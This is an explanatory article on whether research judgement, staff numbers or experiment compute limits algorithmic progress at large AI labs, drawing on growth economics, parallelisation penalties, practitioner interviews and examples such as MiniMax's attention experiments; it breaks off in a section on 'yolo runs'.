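# Whether judgement or headcount limits algorithmic progress in large AI labs

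## How people, computing power and judgement produce better algorithms

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means using better methods and better data to get the same capability from less computing power ("compute"), or more capability from the same compute. Hardware progress, by contrast, makes each unit of compute cheaper. At the roughly threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress estimated in 2024, a model that took 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Comparing real models shows the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly on around a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

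Large AI labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, find better algorithms mostly by trial and error. Staff can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a large model will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it and compare the two. Each experiment needs someone to write the code, chips to run it on, and a decision that it is a better use of those chips than the other experiments the lab could run. People disagree about which of these three limits the speed of progress.

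### One idea's way through a lab

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI development, sketches a typical month at an AI lab. Most of the lab's compute goes into one big new training run. Teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with "mini" runs in between to test and debug code. The better ideas move up to larger tests, and a few end up in the big run. While one team writes code, another team's experiments use the chips.

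That is a forecasters' sketch, not a record of any particular lab, but it fits what practitioners describe. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research institute Epoch AI, three of them current or recent employees of large industry labs. Together, their accounts describe a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result.

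Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model wastes computation on attention, the operation that compares each word in a text with the others, and proposes "sparse" attention, which skips most of the comparisons. The researcher and their colleagues have other ideas too, so someone has to choose this one before there are any results. That choice is quick. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much planning and hypotheses matter to a project, but their descriptions suggest that researchers spend little time specifically on them.

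The next stage, writing and debugging the code, takes people's time but hardly any computing power. The code does not work at first, and runs on tiny models serve mainly to find bugs. One interviewee expected five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method, and all eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming.

Next, the team chooses which hyperparameters to vary in a small test (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the model), because sparse attention may need different values to perform well. The team then waits while the test runs. If the sparse model comes out 1% better, the gain may be due to chance, because even two runs of identical code differ a little. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark in which human experts and AI models direct experiments on a fixed compute budget, the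 strongest experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and afterwards discarded any single-run gain smaller than it.

An idea that improves a small model may help more or less at full size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that measured efficiency gains depend strongly on the amount of compute involved, and that growth in compute may account for much of what looks like a stream of new inventions. If so, a small test can make a good idea look worse than it is, or a poor one look better. The team therefore needs larger tests, which cost much more, and somebody has to choose which few of the ideas that did well in small tests get one.

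If sparse attention passes, engineers rewrite the prototype to run efficiently across a big cluster, and the lab decides whether to build it into the main training run. This decision puts the most compute at risk, because a flaw that shows up only at full scale can damage that run, which uses most of the lab's compute.

| Step | Hands | Machines | Decision made before the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
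| Proposal | Few | None | Which idea to try |
| Coding and debugging | Many | Few | Which possible cause of a fault to check first |
| Small test | Few | Some | Which settings to vary, and what to compare with |
| Larger test | Some | Many | Which survivors deserve the cost |
| Main training run | Many | Most of the lab's compute | Whether to include the change at all |

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into *experiment selection*, which means thinking up ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply, and *experiment implementation*, which means coding, running and monitoring experiments. They expect AI to take over implementation sooner, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an experiment was worth running.

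Research judgement and coding overlap in places. Owen's interviewees explained that when researchers get an unexpected result while coding, they guess the cause and test the guess. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does not separate the two skills at all. Its author sees early research judgement as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. If so, an AI system that gets good at long coding projects also gains some of that judgement. One of Owen's interviewees said that writing the code yourself is part of how you come to understand something truly new. A researcher who hands over all the coding might therefore judge less well.

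### Research taste

Researchers call this judgement "research taste", meaning skill at choosing problems, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn divide it into nearly the same parts. Chris Olah, an AI researcher, used the term more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. The difference matters when someone claims that a person or a machine has taste, because evidence of skill at one part may not be evidence of skill at the others.

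In the sparse-attention example, choosing the problem means deciding to spend a month making attention more efficient instead of cleaning up training data. Designing the experiment means finding a comparison in which only attention differs. Interpreting the result means recognising that a 1% gain is within the noise, or that it came from a changed learning rate rather than from sparse attention.

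Some parts of judgement take longer to learn than others. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch, a small experiment gives a result within about a week. Finding out whether a problem was worth choosing may take months, so, as Olah points out, researchers get feedback on their choice of problems only a few times a year.

Nobody can observe judgement directly, so labs and colleagues rely on track records of who backed successful ideas early. These records are evidence, but each contains so few bets that luck can strongly affect it. Suppose one ambitious bet in four succeeds, regardless of who makes it. If 64 researchers each make three bets, on average one will get all three right by chance (64 × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1), and people will hear about that one. Christian Szegedy recalled that most of his best work came from ideas everybody else dismissed. Olah, a fellow researcher, thought there was a lot of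 truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who pursued dismissed ideas and failed are seldom asked for advice.

A track record is better evidence of judgement when it includes the failures and the compute spent, and when the researcher recorded each choice before seeing the result. It also helps to know who did the rest of the work, because a mediocre idea implemented by excellent engineers can beat a good idea implemented badly. Jaffe and Sherburn address this last problem by giving every participant, human or machine, the same AI coder and the same budget, so that differences in the outcome come mainly from the participants' choices.

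### Taste times throughput

The simplest formula for how these things combine, and the one at the core of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by the group behind AI 2027, is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Experiment throughput is the number of experiments of a given size that a lab completes in a given time. Taste is how much the lab's average experiment yields, relative to one chosen by a typical researcher, whose taste is set at 1. Research effort is throughput multiplied by taste, so a lab that completes 100 experiments a month with a taste of 1 puts in 100 units of effort. Doubling throughput raises this to 200, and so does running the same 100 experiments a month but choosing ones that yield twice as much on average. Doing both raises it to 400.

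The symmetry between taste and compute comes partly from the choice of units. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste by the compute it saves. Somebody who needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a score that takes an expert 40 hours has twice the expert's taste. Doubling taste is therefore worth as much as doubling compute by definition. In their set-up, doubling compute means using a chip that runs twice as fast, which is better than having two chips.

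*Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished draft of a simulation by the AI Futures authors, defines taste differently, as the number of candidate experiments a team draws at random before running the best one. A team with a taste of 4, for example, runs the best of four. If the candidates' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chosen experiment would be worth 0.50 on average with one candidate, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. The draft instead assumes that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, which makes having more candidates more useful. Even so, going from one candidate to two can never double the average value, because the better of two experiments is not worth more than both together. A claim that one researcher has "three times the taste" of another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how taste is measured.

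Throughput depends on both the engineers who set up experiments and the chips that run them. If a lab's engineers can prepare 200 experiments a month but its chips can run only 100, throughput is 100 a month. In practice, engineers with spare time can partly make up for a shortage of chips by shrinking experiments or catching bugs before they waste a run. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another as the elasticity of substitution. Hiring twice as many engineers also less than doubles the number of experiments they prepare, because ten people working at once achieve less than one person working ten times as long. This loss is called the parallelisation penalty.

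*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the standard economic model of ideas, in which ideas can get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A lab may then have to keep raising its research effort just to improve its algorithms at a steady rate.

### Importance and bottlenecks

The bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise progress most. If a lab's engineers can prepare 200 experiments but its chips can run only 100, the bottleneck is compute. Doubling the chips would let the lab run 200 experiments, while doubling the engineers would leave it at 100. The engineers are still important, because nothing would run without them. Good judgement could likewise be necessary for every success a lab has had and still not be the bottleneck this year.

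The hours people spend are also a poor guide. *Pseudocode for the model* divides the time for one experiment into designing the experiment, designing the software, programming, running and analysing. Suppose these take 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 0.5 weeks respectively, five weeks in all. An AI system that did the software design and programming instantly would leave three weeks of work, so the team would finish experiments 1.67 times as fast, the most that faster coding alone could achieve. Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*) if a share *f* of the work becomes practically instant and the rest stays as it was. Here *f* is 0.4, and a tenfold speed-up would require it to reach 0.9.

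Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that an AI system that made coding about 100 times faster would make algorithmic progress only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for runs to finish, discuss the results and work out what to try next. Part of that gain would come from using chips better. For instance, a lab could give all its chips to the most promising project for a while, which makes little sense when coding is slow because the chips would sit idle while the code was being written. Both authors call the fivefold figure a guess.

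The bottleneck can also change over time, so two people who name different bottlenecks may be thinking of different years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) predicts that further gains in automated coding will matter less and less as a lab becomes limited by its experiment compute, which is the compute it uses to test ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve users.

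Doubling taste and doubling throughput have the same effect in the formula, so it cannot settle whether judgement or headcount limits progress. People disagree about how much more of each a lab could get, and about whether throughput depends mainly on staff or on computing power. On the headcount view, labs have more good ideas than people to try them, so the number of researchers and engineers sets the pace. On the judgement view, most of the experiments a lab could run would teach it little, so the pace depends on who picks them. On the compute view, the computing power available for experiments limits what more staff or better judgement can achieve.

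Forecasters often choose people, computing power or judgement as the main input to their models before they have evidence for that choice. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the number of human researchers to represent research effort. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* counts only experiment compute, on the grounds that this is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. The AI Futures researchers expect better judgement, or "taste", to be the main driver if AI ever improves AI in a self-reinforcing loop. A forecast that relies on one of these assumptions is not evidence for it.

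Whether headcount or judgement is the limit has large consequences because AI can add labour cheaply before it can supply judgement. In 2024, all eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the next five years to centre on tasks such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. A lab can run thousands of copies of an AI coder. If headcount is the limit, those copies should speed up algorithmic progress a great deal. If judgement is the limit, many of them will be busy with experiments that were not worth running. If compute is the limit, they will spend much of their time waiting for chips. AI systems have since begun to acquire some judgement. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the best model they tested designed and interpreted experiments better than their expert baseline, which was the best human attempt at each task. The benchmark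 supplied the problems, so it did not test how well the model would choose them.

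## The case that the number of researchers is the limit

On the headcount view, a lab has more worthwhile experiments than its staff can build. Suppose its researchers have listed 300 ideas, 100 of which deserve a test, and its engineers can set up 20 tests a month. The lab will need five months to get through the 100 good ideas, even if it tests only those. With twice as many engineers, it will need two and a half. This view is compatible with some experiments being far better than others. It requires only that good ones are plentiful and that the lab has the chips to run them.

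### Where the hours went in 2024

This view matches what AI researchers told Owen in 2024 about their working days. One said that coding was "taking up all the time from people". Another said that people in AI who did not do engineering themselves almost always managed people who did. Running experiments also took labour. One interviewee kept a painstaking spreadsheet of training jobs and had to consult the cluster's documentation to submit them.

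Owen also showed the eight interviewees two tasks that were too hard for the AI systems of the time. One was to add sparse attention to an existing model and measure the effect, and the other was to fix a bug in code for Nvidia chips. Five predicted that an AI able to do work like the sparse-attention task would significantly speed up AI research, and six predicted the same for the debugging task. Some interviewees' descriptions of their work implied that such a system could do the work that fills half their hours. If so, by Amdahl's law, it could at most double each researcher's output. One of the more pessimistic interviewees called an improvement of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

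These interviews are now dated and record only eight people's impressions. They show that experiments needed a great deal of engineering time, but not that this time limited progress. One interviewee warned that automation could affect progress much more, or much less, than the share of hours suggests, and three thought that a shortage of compute might be an obstacle.

### The idea production function

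The headcount view has deeper roots in the economics of growth. Economists use an equation called the idea production function to describe how research turns into progress. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes it as

Ȧ/A = R^λ / A^β

*A* is the stock of ideas, which for an AI lab would be the efficiency of its algorithms. *Ȧ* is the increase in *A* per unit of time, so *Ȧ/A* is the growth rate. *R* is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add. Doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size can keep up the same percentage growth forever, but if β is above zero, each advance makes the next one of the same percentage harder.

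Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a team of 100 people doubles the efficiency of a lab's algorithms in a year. The same 100 people would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the lab would have to double its staff every year.

Earlier growth models in effect set β to zero, so that a larger number of researchers meant permanently faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, rejected this because research had expanded enormously in industrialised economies without growth speeding up. The simple headcount view, that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the growth rate, fails for the same reason. The headcount view is still tenable if it claims instead that steady progress needs an ever larger number of researchers.

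In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much more research effort it takes to sustain the same rate of progress. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, that growth rate stayed the same while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. If λ is 1, this makes β about 0.2 (7 divided by 35). They found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and more than 85% of the companies they examined. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth fell somewhat, which Jones translates into a β of about 3.

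If λ is 1, tripling the efficiency of algorithms every year requires the number of researchers to grow by a factor of 3^β every year. That is about 25% a year if β is 0.2, which a growing company can manage, but 27-fold a year if β is 3, which no company could sustain. So if progress has been steady at about threefold a year, either β is far below 3 for AI or something other than headcount, such as compute, has supplied much of the growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same kind of equation to software, arguably the closest proxy for AI research.

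Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the 2017 paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find when measured against constant percentage growth, but asks why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and his co-authors partly agree, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. This objection matters less for AI, where people usually measure algorithmic progress as a multiple per year.

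A more serious problem for the headcount view is that Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from spending. They divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of such workers the money could have hired. A company that pays one brilliant researcher three times that wage therefore appears to have three researchers, and an AI lab that hired nobody but bought more chips would appear to have more researchers too. The findings show that steady progress has needed ever more research input, but not whether that input has to be people, talent or equipment.

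### Can better researchers replace more researchers?

Jones also argues for numbers over quality because better education makes a researcher more productive only by a fixed amount, and the gains end once everyone has had it, whereas the number of researchers can keep growing for as long as the population does. If the team of 100 in the example above doubled its research taste after the first year, the next three doublings of efficiency would take one, two and four years instead of two, four and eight. That is a large gain, but progress would still slow down unless the lab kept doubling its taste.

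*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this argument to automated researchers. In its model, more efficient algorithms increase AI labour as population growth increases human labour, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. If AI researchers become more capable but need no less compute to run, their number stays fixed, and a fixed number cannot produce exponential growth.

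The argument is strong for humans, because children do not inherit what their parents learned and must start again at school. It is weaker for AI, because developers can build each model on what they learned from the last. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that AI systems could improve their research taste much more quickly than humans can. But he also notes, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), that most models of AI self-improvement rely mainly on an increase in the number of researchers.

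### The slow corporations argument

Growth economics draws on decades of data from other industries. The 2025 essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* instead reasons directly about AI labs, by asking readers to imagine three companies. Each has a total of 10 million H100-years of computing (an H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year), but they have very different amounts of labour.

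| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median for a leading lab | Mixed, as in a leading lab that has hired fast | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp stands for a leading AI lab a few years from now. The argument compares it with SlowCorp, a weaker version with a fifth of the staff, nobody of above-median ability, and a fiftieth of the time. Most people intuitively expect SlowCorp to achieve much less, even with the same total compute. The essay's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output.

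The author then improves NormalCorp by a similar amount. The result, AutomatedCorp, represents a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as humans and so fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. If the step down to SlowCorp slows progress by a factor of ten, the step up to AutomatedCorp should speed it up by at least about a factor of ten. The author's best guess is a factor of 20. The staff grows 50-fold in the step up but shrinks only fivefold in the step down, because the author allows for a parallelisation penalty that gets worse as a company grows.

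Somebody who expects automation to achieve little therefore has to explain why having less labour would slow progress so much when having more would speed it up so little. Labs may already have hired people up to the point where more would hardly help. The author replies with another thought experiment, in which aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans do AI research with the same amount of compute. The aliens could make the same argument about their own labs, and the faster lab they had trouble imagining would be an ordinary human one. Unless somebody can show that the returns to labour happen to run out at about the human level, humans have no better reason than the aliens to expect little from more labour.

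Commenters raised several objections to the argument. One noted that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher and could not finish a normal training run in a week. Today's labs have built their methods around a certain ratio of people to chips, and a company would struggle if that ratio suddenly changed a lot. If researchers had always been few and chips plentiful, SlowCorp would have automated far more of its testing. The commenter thought it would still be slower than NormalCorp but could not say by how much. This objection seriously weakens the argument, because the argument's only evidence is the reader's sense of how badly SlowCorp would do, and part of that sense comes from imagining a company that is unprepared.

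Another commenter expected progress to be limited by the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models, which is a version of the compute view. A third doubted the value of the extra staff, since a thousand research groups working in parallel might produce the same 20 insights 50 times. That commenter accepted the general argument but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a 20-fold one.

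A further difficulty for the headcount view is that the companies differ in the speed and talent of their workers as well as the number, so the argument supports the claim that labour matters, but not the claim that headcount does. The author even assumes that numbers matter fairly little at this scale. By the essay's estimate, a 50-fold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 people is worth only about three times as much labour, so the rest of AutomatedCorp's advantage has to come from speed and talent.

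### The parallelisation penalty

The threefold figure comes from the parallelisation penalty, the loss from having many people work at once. Forecasters usually express it as an exponent, λ, in the idea production function. A lab that multiplies its staff by *n* gets *n*^λ times as much work done. If λ is 0.5, ten times the staff does about 3.2 times the work, and a hundred times the staff does ten times the work.

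| Exponent | 10 times the staff | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 19 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.1 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

Progress grows more slowly than headcount for several reasons. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and a lab gains nothing from discovering the same form of sparse attention twice. They also have to keep each other informed, and the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, researchers can't design a larger test until the small one has finished. And a lab that has already hired the best people it can find has to hire less able ones as it grows.

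Automation affects some of these causes more than others. A lab can copy its best automated researcher, so it does not run out of talent, and the copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to give labs a large one-time gain in how many researchers they can use at once. But copies of one model share its blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's ideas more than humans do. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

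Nobody knows the right exponent. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main results and 0.75 as a check, and they report that economists have reached no consensus. One economist has considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers can help each other. They also expect the penalty to be harsher for a lab that doubles its staff in a year than for one that grows slowly, which would limit any sudden jump from automation. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled earlier estimates because they varied so much that the size of the effect was hard to judge. The slow corporations essay gives 0.4 as about the harshest value its author has heard of, which the author believes came from studies of software engineering.

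The exponent is difficult to measure because adding researchers and running out of easy ideas both reduce the progress per researcher, and both happen as a field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that data on the whole economy cannot easily separate the two effects. The exponent may also change as researchers are added. A rapidly growing population of AI researchers would probably divide up the easily divisible tasks first, so each further increase would help less than the one before.

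### Is there a ceiling?

Trammell thinks that even a low exponent overstates the effect of adding researchers, because with an exponent of 0.3 a lab could still make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough of them. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process several times. AI research has the same problem, since parts of a training run can't start until earlier parts finish.

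He therefore adds a second quantity to the standard model. He calls it parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate the work of many AI agents, are one example. This technology limits how many researchers a lab can usefully employ at any given time. The number of researchers determines the pace of progress up to that limit, after which extra researchers add nothing until somebody improves the technology.

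Trammell thinks history favours the headcount view, because parallelisation technology has usually improved fast enough for a lack of research input to be the more important bottleneck. Automation could change this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than ever before. If parallelisation technology keeps pace with the number of researchers, AI that improves AI could still make progress ever faster, as the standard models predict. If it lags behind the number of researchers but improves faster than the algorithms, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly than the algorithms, automation might raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell does not claim to know which will happen, and says that researchers have barely studied the question.

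To help find the ceiling, he proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents get the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT with less compute, and the same amount of time. The ceiling would be the point at which extra agents mostly duplicated each other's work. Keeping the time fixed would help to separate the penalty for working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

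METR (2026) estimated the returns to human effort on a similar problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Paying for more work therefore still produces progress, at least on a model small enough for experiments to be cheap. We can't work out the exponent from this figure, because we don't know whether ten people would have found the same improvements ten times as fast as one person.

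### More workers or faster workers

The penalty applies to additional workers, not to faster ones. A researcher who thinks and codes 50 times as fast has no extra colleagues to inform and no extra colleagues whose work might overlap with theirs. With an exponent of 0.5, a lab would need 2,500 times as many people to match a 50-fold increase in everyone's speed. The slow corporations author gave the same answer to the commenter who worried about duplicated insights. Even at an exponent of 0.4, the 50-fold increase in staff would be worth about a fivefold speedup, and the AI researchers would also be 50 times faster.

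Faster researchers can shorten an experiment only so much, because they do not make the training run finish sooner. In the five-week experiment described in the previous section, the run took two weeks. A researcher who did everything else 50 times as fast would finish in just over two weeks, about 2.4 times as quickly as before. To gain more than that, the lab would have to run several experiments at once, which takes more chips, or shorten the runs.

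A lab that automates research can, to some extent, trade the number of its AI researchers for their speed. In the slow corporations essay, the lab devotes the equivalent of two million H100s to AI researchers, enough to run 10 million at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. Both groups would do the same amount of work if there were no parallelisation penalty, but with an exponent of 0.5, the 200,000 fast researchers would do about seven times as much as the 10 million slow ones, as long as they did not have to wait for experiments. A lab short of labour would then do better to make its AI researchers faster than to run as many as possible.

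## The case that judgement about experiments is the limit

A lab can have any number of fast researchers and still make slow progress if they run the wrong experiments. On the judgement view, this is the main risk, because nobody can find out which experiments are worth running without using a lot of resources.

### More combinations than anyone can test

A lab can't test every combination of hyperparameters, so somebody has to decide which ones not to try. Twenty hyperparameters with only three settings each, such as a low, a medium and a high learning rate, have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. A lab that tested 10,000 of them a day would need about 950 years to try them all, and a lab ten times as large would still need about 95.

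The figure somewhat overstates the problem. If the effect of each setting didn't depend on the others, a team could change one at a time, which would take 41 runs (a starting point, plus two alternatives for each of the twenty settings). The difficulty is that some settings interact. Sparse attention might work well only with a lower learning rate, for example, and a team that varied the two separately would never find out. The team therefore has to vary some settings together and guess which ones.

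*A scientific approach to improving model performance*, Google's guide for practitioners, sorts hyperparameters into three groups. "Scientific" hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the team wants to measure. "Nuisance" hyperparameters must be retuned for each option to make the comparison fair. "Fixed" ones stay the same throughout. In a test of sparse attention, the attention pattern would be scientific, the learning rate a nuisance, and the number of layers perhaps fixed. If one hyperparameter is scientific, one is a nuisance and 18 are fixed, the 3.5 billion combinations shrink to nine. Software can search those nine automatically, but if the team fixed a hyperparameter that should have varied, it may reject sparse attention because that hyperparameter was badly set.

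### What a good choice is worth

The AI Futures draft simulation gives a way to quantify such choices. In it, a team with taste *T* runs the best of *T* random candidate experiments, meaning the one with the highest expected gain relative to the working time it needs. If the payoffs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, small gains are common, larger ones are increasingly rare, and only about 5% of experiments are worth more than 3.

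With one candidate, the team gets 1 on average. A second candidate has a one-in-two chance of being the better one, and when it is, it beats the first by 1 on average, which is a peculiarity of the exponential distribution. So it adds ½. The third adds ⅓, by the same reasoning, and the average payoff of the best of *T* is

1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*T*

For ten candidates this comes to about 2.9. A team without any judgement could also find the best of the ten, but it would have to run them all, using the compute of ten runs where a team with judgement needs only one.

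A lab that raised its taste from 1 to 10 would therefore get 2.9 times as much from every experiment. If the parallelisation exponent is 0.5, matching that by hiring would take about 8.6 times as many people, and enough chips to keep them busy. The gains from judgement also diminish, since going from ten candidates to twenty adds only 0.7 to the multiple.

How much judgement is worth depends heavily on how unequal the experiments are:

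| Spread of payoffs (average 1 in each case) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| One in 10 is worth 10, the rest nothing | 1.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| One in 100 is worth 100, the rest nothing | 2.0 | 9.6 | 63 |

Even superb judgement can hardly double a lab's progress if experiments are all about equally valuable, but it can multiply progress many times over if a few experiments hold nearly all the value. The draft assumes the second case, a heavy-tailed distribution. Nobody has measured the distribution inside a lab, so the table shows only what would have to be true for the judgement view to hold.

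The model also overstates how good judgement is, because it assumes the team always recognises the best candidate. A researcher who recognised the best of ten half the time, and otherwise picked at random, would average just under 2.0 in the exponential case instead of 2.9. The most valuable ideas are probably the hardest to recognise, since an idea worth a hundred ordinary ones may look quite unlike anything that has worked before.

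### Tricks that fail at scale

Sholto Douglas, who then worked on Google's Gemini models, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that some changes that help small models hurt large ones. Researchers test an idea at several sizes and draw a trend line through the results, but they never know whether the trend will continue. They have to guess, partly by intuition, which small gains will matter. So a lab with poor judgement can't rely on testing everything on small models and keeping whatever works.

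Small experiments cannot show whether a change improves an ability that small models lack. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, cites findings that models do no better than chance on some benchmarks until developers train them with a great deal of compute.

Running more small experiments does not make the changes that pass them more likely to help a large model. Suppose a lab has 100 candidate changes, of which 10 would help a large model. A small test passes 8 of those 10, but also 27 of the 90 that would not help, so only 23% of the 35 that pass are useful. If the lab can run only ten large tests, it will find two or three improvements on average. Testing 1,000 candidates instead would produce 350 that pass, but the useful share would still be 23%. A stricter pass mark would help only if the useless changes also tended to score lower in small tests. Suppose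 instead that somebody can spot two-thirds of the false successes before the large tests. That leaves 8 useful changes and 9 useless ones, and the same ten large tests would find nearly five improvements on average.

The Chinese company MiniMax had this trouble with a form of attention that needs less compute. Haohai Sun's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* says the company had earlier combined it with full attention. Small models with this mixed design did as well as full-attention models on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale the mixed design was clearly worse at reasoning that links several steps. The team devised a measure of this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match full attention, though Sun did not know whether the measure would remain a good guide at still larger scales. MiniMax went back to full attention for its M2 model.

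Later figures suggest that the choice of test mattered as well as the size of the model. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* summarises a comparison by MiniMax in which a mixed design and full attention both scored 99 on two tests with texts of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). With texts of 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 on a word-extraction task and the mixed design scored 72. A team that tried only the shorter texts would have concluded that the mixed design, which needs less compute, performed as well as full attention.

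Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention, but many readers took the post to mean that the approach was dead. Scholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, objected that MiniMax had claimed no such thing. MiniMax has since turned to a new sparse attention mechanism for its M3 model, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*. The episode is good evidence that small tests mislead, but weaker evidence for the judgement view, because a larger run exposed the fault and larger runs take compute. The judgement view also requires that some people can tell in advance which small results will hold up.

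Improvements can also interfere with each other, so a lab cannot simply add up its successful experiments. Twenty changes that each passed a test alone form 190 pairs, any of which might clash. Sun pointed out that architectures respond differently to different data and training methods, so an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result today.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) offer evidence against this view in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They argue that small models give misleading results mainly because researchers tune them too little. They tried to predict the performance of larger models from models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they found no reliable trend. With 64 they found a rough trend, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models need this much tuning because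 good combinations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

Small runs use little enough compute to make such thorough tuning practical. When a model's parameters and training data grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used small runs to revisit where to put the normalisation layers that keep a model's internal values in a stable range, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. About 1,500 small runs, which together used less compute than five runs with a billion parameters, pointed to the same answer.

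But the runs alone did not settle the question. One reasonable way of extending the trend lines showed the losing design eventually overtaking the winner. The researchers preferred the other answer because it held where they had data and because the losing design had been harder to tune throughout. They also already knew which answer was right, which someone facing a new question would not. Their largest model had 268 million parameters, far fewer than a leading lab's, and their method does not cover changes to the training data. Careful small experiments can therefore replace some of the guesswork, but Lourie and colleagues say that working at small scale requires judgement.

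### Yolo runs

Researchers traditionally change one thing at a time, but they sometimes skip most of the small tests and do a "yolo run", named after the slogan "you only live once". *The return of 'YOLO'* reproduces a definition by the AI researcher Jason Wei, in which a researcher builds an ambitious new model without first making sure that each part works. The researcher relies mostly on intuition to set the hyperparameters, decide which parts matter and anticipate problems, and makes choices that are not obvious to the rest of the team.

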